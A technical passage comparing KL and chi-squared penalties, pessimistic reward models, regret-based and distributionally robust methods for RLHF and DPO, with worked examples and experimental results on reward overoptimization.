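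This takes on the order of R/β samples, up to logarithmic factors, because the largest weight is at most about R/β. Sampling from the KL policy can take e^(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.05, the chi-squared policy needs about 20 samples, and the KL policy up to about 485 million. Since β now sets how cautious the policy is, N controls only the amount of computation. Increasing N never pushes the true reward below a floor set by β, whereas best-of-N has no such floor.

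The experiments used mathematics and chemistry questions, four reward models and several language models. With the small model Phi-3-Mini and the weakest reward model, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of elementary-school mathematics problems, by 5.6% relative to π0, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the two stronger reward models, which have 3 and 7 billion parameters, best-of-8,192 did slightly better on GSM8K, with gains of 12.1% against 12.0% and 13.1% against 12.4%. InferenceTimePessimism had the higher average in eight of the twelve combinations of task and reward model for Phi-3-Mini, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favored InferenceTimePessimism because the table reports results for its best β but uses a fixed N for best-of-N.

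Huang, Block and colleagues suspect that the χ² method's advantage is hard to see on tasks with right-or-wrong answers. If π0 is correct a tenth of the time, the policy that gives only correct answers, in the same proportions as π0, multiplies the probability of each by 10, so its average and largest density ratios are equal. When these ratios are equal, their theory predicts that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to optimal. The χ² method should gain more when quality varies continuously, for example when judges grade whole proofs rather than just final answers.

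### Where KL does better than the example suggests

Both the four-action example and the proof that KL fails assume that the KL policy optimizes the fitted reward r̂ without adjustment. In *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) subtract a safety margin from r̂ before optimizing. For a finite set of responses, the margin is proportional to 1/√(nπ0(y)). In the example, the margin for action C exceeds the whole reward range, while the margin for A shrinks toward zero as n grows, so C no longer looks attractive.

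With this margin, KL needs only single-policy coverage. The number of samples needed is proportional to 1/d, where d is the allowed shortfall, and the coverage factor cannot be removed. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) also describes single-policy coverage as necessary and sufficient. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) obtains the same 1/d rate for pessimistic methods when the arguments of KL are swapped.

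For χ² and other penalties whose f curves upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere, Zhao and colleagues find that the plain estimate is enough and that the rate does not depend on coverage. This does not establish a decisive advantage for χ², because they measure the shortfall in the penalized objective rather than in true reward. With a very strong penalty, the best policy and the learned policy both stay close to π0, so the shortfall is tiny even if nothing has been learned. When the shortfall is measured in true reward, the number of samples needed grows at least like 1/d², as it does in the guarantee for χPO.

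*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) argues that a KL penalty works without any safety margin. Every policy that is optimal for some candidate reward has a bounded density ratio to π0, so plain estimates are enough to prove good rates. However, the bound is e^(R/β), where R is the reward range. It is about 2.7 when β = R, but about 485 million when β = R/20.

*Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, November 2026) shows that this dependence on β is real, in tasks with many steps and data from π0 itself. Optimizing the plain estimate under KL can lose a constant fraction of the largest possible return when β is below about H/log n, where H is the effective number of steps, even if the data cover the best policy well. This happens when π0 rarely tries many of the available actions. The threshold has the same 1/log n form as in the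 four-action example. A pessimistic version of the KL method does not fail in this way.

The objection to a KL penalty is therefore to trusting r̂ on rare responses while β is small. A χ² penalty provides the necessary caution on its own, whereas a KL penalty needs a separate estimate of the reward model's uncertainty. This is a practical reason to prefer χ² for language models, because Huang and colleagues regard estimating that uncertainty as perhaps the greatest barrier to pessimistic training.

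Collecting new comparisons during training weakens the contrast further, because the data then include responses that the current policy favors. Wu and colleagues analyze this online setting for all f-divergences that keep every response's probability above zero, which include the mixture of KL and χ² but not χ² alone. Their optimistic algorithm adds a bonus for uncertain responses, and its total shortfall over T rounds grows only like log T for all of these divergences. The constant is 1 for KL, smaller for the mixture, and at least 1 for KL with its arguments swapped. The mixture also had a smaller shortfall than KL in simulations with ten actions. Here too, each method is scored on its own penalized objective, so the smaller constant does not show that the mixture yields more true reward.

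### Long outputs

The most serious objection to χ² concerns length. Since 1 + χ²(π‖π0) is the average of (π/π0)² under π0, it multiplies over independent tokens, whereas KL adds. Suppose π0 chooses between two equally likely options at each token, and training raises the probability of one of them from 50% to 66%. Each token then contributes a factor of 1.1 to 1 + χ², and 0.051 to KL. Over 500 tokens,

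- 1 + χ² = 1.1^500 ≈ 5 × 10^20
- KL = 500 · 0.051 ≈ 25

The bound ε√χ² is then about 22 billion times ε, which is too large to be informative about any real reward model. To keep √χ² at 10 over 500 tokens, training could raise the probability of the favored option only from 50% to about 55%. A consistent but harmless change of tone could easily exceed that. The guarantee for χPO is similarly weak when the comparison policy differs slightly from π0 at every token.

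Longer responses don't weaken the guarantee when a policy selects among whole responses that π0 already writes. Best-of-100 has a χ² divergence of at most 99, whether the responses have 5 tokens or 5,000. The best policy under the mixed penalty has a similar limit, because its density ratio never exceeds 1 + R/β, so its χ² divergence never exceeds R/β. This also limits how far the policy can move from π0. With R = 1 and β = 0.005, it can make a response at most 201 times as likely, about as much as best-of-200 can. That is too little for a developer who wants a model to write in a way that π0 almost never does.

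KL's limit of e^(R/β) doesn't depend on length either, as long as R bounds the reward of the whole response. If rewards accumulate over H steps, as they may for an agent, Liu gives the factor as e^(H/β). This holds only when the policy alone determines what happens next. When the environment responds at random, the best policy can have a larger ratio, and Liu proves a weaker form of coverage instead.

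One reply to the objection is that the token-level divergence overstates the danger. If the reward error depends only on a few features of a response, such as its length and politeness, the inequality holds with the χ² divergence between the distributions of those features. That divergence is never larger than the one over full texts and may be much smaller, since most changes in wording don't affect the features. Similarly, the coverage measure in Zhao and colleagues' upper bound captures how much two candidate reward functions can disagree on a response if they agree on average under π0. For rewards linear in d features, its average under π0 is d, however long the responses are. But Huang and colleagues say their proof techniques appear unable to handle such measures, and for neural networks the measure has to be approximated. A χPO penalty also acts on the full text, so it discourages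 harmless changes of wording along with harmful ones.

A developer could instead penalize the sum of the χ² divergences at each token, which is 50 in the example. This makes the penalty manageable but loses the guarantee for errors that depend on the whole response, because 500 small shifts can all raise the probability of the same overrated text. Caps on individual tokens fail for the same reason.

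The developer could instead go back to KL. If the error is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, the KL bound σ√(2 KL) is about 7σ in the example, whereas χ² gives no usable bound. However, fitting r̂ to comparisons does not guarantee this assumption about the error's tails. It limits the mean squared error under π0, but an error with a small mean square need not be sub-Gaussian with a small σ.

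## Worst cases that a divergence penalty does not cover

A divergence penalty depends only on how far each response's probability has moved from π0. Suppose π0 is equally likely to produce two summaries, and the reward model scores both at 3. One resembles thousands of summaries that annotators compared, while the other is written as a dialogue, a format no annotator saw. Under a KL or χ² penalty, the resulting policy is still equally likely to produce either summary, although the dialogue's score is much more likely to be wrong.

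### Putting the caution into the reward

One remedy is to make the reward model itself cautious. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, do this with a method called pessimistic reward fine-tuning, or PET. It starts from an ordinary reward model and adjusts it to find the reward function r that minimizes

E_π[r] − E_π0[r] + w · (prediction loss of r on the comparisons)

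Here π is best-of-n sampling from the fine-tuned model, with r as the reward. The first two terms are the gain that optimization appears to achieve, and the adversary tries to make this gain small. The third term discourages the adversary from choosing a reward function that contradicts the annotators, and the weight w sets how strongly.

Suppose r is a times a summary's accuracy plus b times its length, and the two summaries in every recorded pair had the same length. The comparisons then do not constrain b. Ordinary fitting might end at b = 0.5, and training on that reward would produce ever longer summaries. Under PET, if b is far from zero, best-of-n can raise the reward by picking long summaries when b is positive and short ones when it is negative. PET therefore pushes b toward zero, where this apparent gain is smallest. It also pushes a toward zero, but the need to fit the comparisons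 counteracts that.

Games of this kind usually require training a policy and a reward model against each other, which is often unstable. PET avoids this problem because best-of-n already picks the highest-scoring of the n samples, so no other way of choosing among them scores higher under r. In each step, the program draws 64 responses and lowers the score of the highest-scoring one relative to a reference response, while also fitting the recorded choices.

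Xu, Kang and colleagues prove that the resulting best-of-n policy comes close to any other best-of-n policy that the data cover. The shortfall is proportional to (C² + 1)/√N, where N is the number of comparisons and C measures how wrong a reward function can be about the other policy while agreeing with the true reward on the data. An unusual response therefore counts as risky only if the comparisons do not determine its reward. The constant of proportionality again grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

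They tested the method on the TL;DR summarization data with a 1-billion-parameter model. After adjusting the reward, they trained policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. A larger language model judged how often each policy's summaries beat human-written ones.

| Reward model | KL penalty in training | Win rate | KL from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
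| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward ruined the policy, while training on the pessimistic reward gave the best result in the table. Adding the penalty to the pessimistic reward lowered the win rate by almost 5 points. A policy can therefore move 114 nats from its starting point and still write good summaries. If the reward error is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, the proxy could overstate the gain by up to about 15σ under the KL bound at that distance.

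The table doesn't show that pessimism produces better summaries than a KL penalty, since 40.8% and 40.2% are practically the same. In a second test, the policy had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and the true reward was known. The pessimistic reward scored 98.3%, compared with 91.8% for PPO with a KL penalty, 95.0% for DPO and 92.8% for χPO.

The theorem also doesn't explain the result at 114 nats. It covers best-of-n policies, and best-of-64 moves at most about 3.2 nats from the model it samples from. During fine-tuning, the adversary could correct only the errors that appeared among 64 samples. PPO moved much further from the original model, and the theory doesn't guarantee that the reward is still conservative there.

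### Worst-case regret instead of worst-case value

Optimizing a policy against an adversary that lowers the reward of whatever the policy does can make the policy too conservative. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Yikai Wang, Shang Liu and Jose Blanchet propose minimizing the worst-case regret instead. Regret is the gap between the policy's expected reward and that of the best policy under the same reward function. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the regret, which matters because preference comparisons don't determine that constant.

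Their ambiguity set uses a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one must move the outcomes of one distribution to turn it into another. The uncertain distribution here is over reward functions, since different users value the same response differently. A policy's expected reward depends only on the average of these functions, so for each prompt the set reduces to all rewards r with

sum over responses y of |r(y) − r̂(y)| ≤ b

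where b is the adversary's budget. An error of 1 uses the same share of the budget on a rare response as on a common one. Under a KL or χ² penalty, by contrast, the price of an error depends on how often π0 gives the response.

If the adversary wants to lower the policy's expected reward, the best move is to subtract b from the response that the policy gives most often. The worst-case value is

E_π[r̂] − b · (largest probability under π)

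An adversary who wants to raise regret does something quite different. The strongest rival to π is a policy that always gives a single response y. Adding b to the reward of y raises the rival's reward by b and that of π by only b · π(y). The worst-case regret is therefore

b − E_π[r̂] + max over y of { r̂(y) − b · π(y) }

The adversary spends the whole budget on one response, chosen because its proxy reward is high and the policy gives it too rarely.

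To minimize this regret, the policy spreads probability over the top responses until r̂(y) − bπ(y) is equal among those it hedges, and gives any remaining probability to the best one. Here are the two rules applied to the earlier responses A, B and C, with proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 3:

| Budget b | Best policy for worst-case value (A, B, C) | Best policy for worst-case regret (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
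| 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 3 | 0, 0.50, 0.50 | 0, 0.17, 0.83 |
| 6 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.11, 0.28, 0.61 |

At b = 3, the value rule splits its choices evenly between B and C. Its penalty depends only on the largest probability, so once the policy hedges, the split does not depend on which of the two responses scores higher. The regret rule also hedges, but it chooses C five times as often as B because C is the more likely winner.

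Wang, Liu and Blanchet prove that if the true reward ranks the responses in the same order as the proxy, the regret policy's true reward is at least as high as the value policy's, even if the proxy's numbers are badly wrong. If the order is wrong, the result can reverse. In the example, if C were really the worst response, a policy that gives it 83% of the time would do more harm than one that gives it half the time.

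A language model has too many possible responses to list, so the training algorithm works with a small group of samples for each prompt. It is ordinary GRPO except that it adds a bonus to the proxy reward, and the bonus is largest for samples with a high reward and a low probability.

The experiments trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model using one reward model and scored its responses with a larger reward model that was not used in training. The two reward models agreed on 85.7% of pairs. All rewards below are improvements over the initial policy, averaged over five runs.

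| Method | Highest held-out reward | Proxy reward at that point | KL at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret, full version | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| Regret, simpler version | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29.1 |
| Average of several reward models | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |

The worst-case value method did much worse than PPO and GRPO, which use no robustness, so too much caution can hurt performance. The results for regret are more mixed. The simpler version, which gives the whole bonus to one sampled response, did slightly worse than PPO. Regret showed an advantage only when the method spread the bonus over several samples and let the budget b grow during training.

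### Does a better reward replace the penalty?

Wang, Liu and Blanchet object that a KL penalty doesn't repair the proxy, and the form of the best policy under that penalty supports their objection. If the proxy ranks a bad response above a good one, training favors the bad one at every β, and changing β affects only how strongly. A corrected reward can reverse the order.

But a repaired proxy still has errors. At the regret method's best point, its proxy reward had risen by 2.53 and the held-out reward by only 1.43. Wang, Liu and Blanchet also observe that every method they tested can get worse after the policy moves too far from the initial one.

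Their own method relies on KL to set its budget for reward error, which is a base value plus a multiple of KL(π‖π0). It uses this form because the Donsker–Varadhan bound on the average size of the error grows with KL. The same argument justifies a KL penalty, and in both cases it fails when the error is heavy-tailed.

The experiment also lacks the most relevant comparison, which is training with a KL penalty. The penalty was zero in every run, including those with PPO and GRPO. In the summarization test of Xu, Kang and colleagues, PPO with a KL penalty on an ordinary reward did nearly as well as training on the pessimistic reward. The regret results therefore show an advantage over unpenalized training, but it is still unknown whether the method beats a well-chosen KL penalty.

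### When the comparisons come from the wrong population

The average reward error can also rise before any optimization if the mix of prompts changes. Suppose 1% of the prompts in the preference data are legal questions, and the reward model overrates responses to them by 2 and scores all other responses correctly. The average error is 0.02. If 30% of the prompts in actual use are legal questions, the average error rises to 0.60, even if the policy still equals π0. A penalty on π stays at zero because it only compares π with π0 on each prompt.

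The adversary for this problem shifts probability among the training examples, as in the first of the two games. Several groups have added such adversaries to DPO, so that training minimizes the worst-case average loss over an ambiguity set of distributions around the recorded pairs.

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) uses a KL ball in its KLDPO method. The worst-case weight of a preference pair is proportional to exp(loss/τ), so a smaller τ means a stronger adversary. With τ = 1, a pair with a loss of 1.0 gets about 2.5 times the weight of a pair with a loss of 0.1. Training therefore concentrates on the preferences that the policy fits worst.

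In one KLDPO experiment, a small language model learned from preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, with a small weight on anger. It was then evaluated under preferences that shifted gradually toward anger. Ordinary DPO did best near the original mixture and got much worse as the preferences shifted, while KLDPO's performance stayed stable. Training against the adversary protects against this kind of change, in which a preference that was rare among the annotators is common among the users. But the adversary can only reweight recorded pairs, so this training gives no protection for a preference that influenced none of the recorded choices.

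Their other method, WDPO, uses a Wasserstein ball, whose adversary can alter the examples themselves. This covers examples that are close to the data but not in it, which a KL or χ² ball cannot. In practice, WDPO penalizes how sharply the loss changes when the input changes slightly.

Both kinds of protection make learning slower, at least in theory. The proven bound on the error in the policy's parameters shrinks like n^(−1/4) for n comparisons, compared with n^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as much data instead of 4 times. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis would remove this difference.

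### Rare tastes and wrong labels

A pair with a high loss may reflect a minority's taste, but it may also be a mistake. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, aim at mistakes, and their method Dr. DPO weights the pairs in the opposite direction. Its loss is

−β′ log E[exp(−loss/β′)]

where the average is over the recorded pairs. By the Donsker–Varadhan formula, this equals the minimum over Q of E_Q[loss] + β′ KL(Q‖P). They describe the method as guarding against a worst case, but a minimum over Q means that an ally picks the most favorable weights. With β′ = 1, the pair with a loss of 0.1 now gets 2.5 times the weight of the pair with a loss of 1.0. Lam and Wang's ally, who gives outliers less weight, works in the same way.

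To test Dr. DPO, Wu, Xie and colleagues reversed 40% of the preference labels in a dataset of conversations with an AI assistant. GPT-4 chose Dr. DPO's responses over the dataset's preferred ones 61.65% of the time, compared with 49.00% for DPO's. This gap probably exaggerates the benefit, because Dr. DPO's win rate was only 56.67% with the original labels, and wrong labels should not improve a model. The gain was smaller but more believable on a second measure, how often the policy ranks held-out pairs correctly, where Dr. DPO scored 58.83% and DPO 55.23% with reversed labels.

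KLDPO and Dr. DPO each do harm in the setting the other is designed for. KLDPO gives extra weight to reversed labels, which is harmful when there are many of them. Dr. DPO treats a minority's sincere choices as noise. A developer can't tell from the loss on a pair which case applies, but could find out by asking several annotators about the same pair or by recording which group each annotator belongs to.

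### Shifts in the prompts

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) aims to train a model that still works when users' questions differ from those in the training data. It mainly uses a total-variation ball and also tests a χ² ball. With the total-variation ball, the adversary moves a share ρ of the weight in each batch of comparisons from the pairs that the reward model predicts best to the one it predicts worst.

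They trained reward models on 400,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a separate benchmark that checks whether a model prefers the better of two responses:

| Radius ρ | Reasoning | Average over four categories |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 66.8 ± 1.8 | 72.3 ± 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 68.9 ± 0.3 | 72.7 ± 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 71.4 ± 1.6 | 72.9 ± 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 52.1 ± 7.3 | 61.0 ± 4.0 |
| 1.0 | 44.7 ± 10.9 | 46.4 ± 8.7 |

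A moderate radius raised the reasoning score by almost 5 points and hardly changed the average. Doubling that radius made the model much worse than one trained ordinarily. In a more detailed comparison from a single run, one of seven reasoning subsets rose from 47.7 to 61.7, and the other six each changed by less than 5 points. The adversary seems to have helped with one kind of problem that ordinary training neglected. Mandal and colleagues say it isn't clear in advance why robustness should help with reasoning.

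They apply the same idea when training the policy, letting the adversary choose the prompts on which the reward minus the KL penalty is lowest. Here, unlike in the reward-model step, the adversary may put weight on prompts where nothing is wrong, because r̂ includes an arbitrary constant for each prompt and a low constant lowers all of that prompt's rewards. Measuring each prompt's gain over π0 would remove the constant. In their experiments, robust PPO differed little from ordinary PPO at most radii.

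### Which part of the data to distrust

A single ball around the whole dataset lets the adversary change the prompts, responses and preference labels all at once. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues for distrusting only the labels, because more data reduces the uncertainty about prompts and responses, while people's choices stay noisy no matter how many one collects. This is right about sampling error. But more data from an unrepresentative source is still unrepresentative, so the argument gives little reason to ignore shifts in the prompts.

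*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) instead gives the adversary separate budgets for changing the proportions of different groups in the data, the prompts within each group, and the labels. If m is the policy's score gap in favor of the preferred response, the DPO loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), and reversing the label adds exactly m to it. An adversary who may reverse each label with probability ρ therefore adds ρm to the loss whenever m is positive. With ρ = 0.1, the loss for a recorded pair is lowest at a gap of log 9, or about 2.2. The policy then predicts the recorded choice with 90% confidence, whereas ordinary DPO would keep pushing the gap higher.

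Separate budgets let a developer guard against a change in the user population without also assuming that the labels are bad. But the developer must know which groups the data contain and choose a radius for each kind of shift. The error bound in TPO's guarantee shrinks only as the inverse fourth root of the smallest group's size, and the groups that most need protection often have the fewest comparisons.
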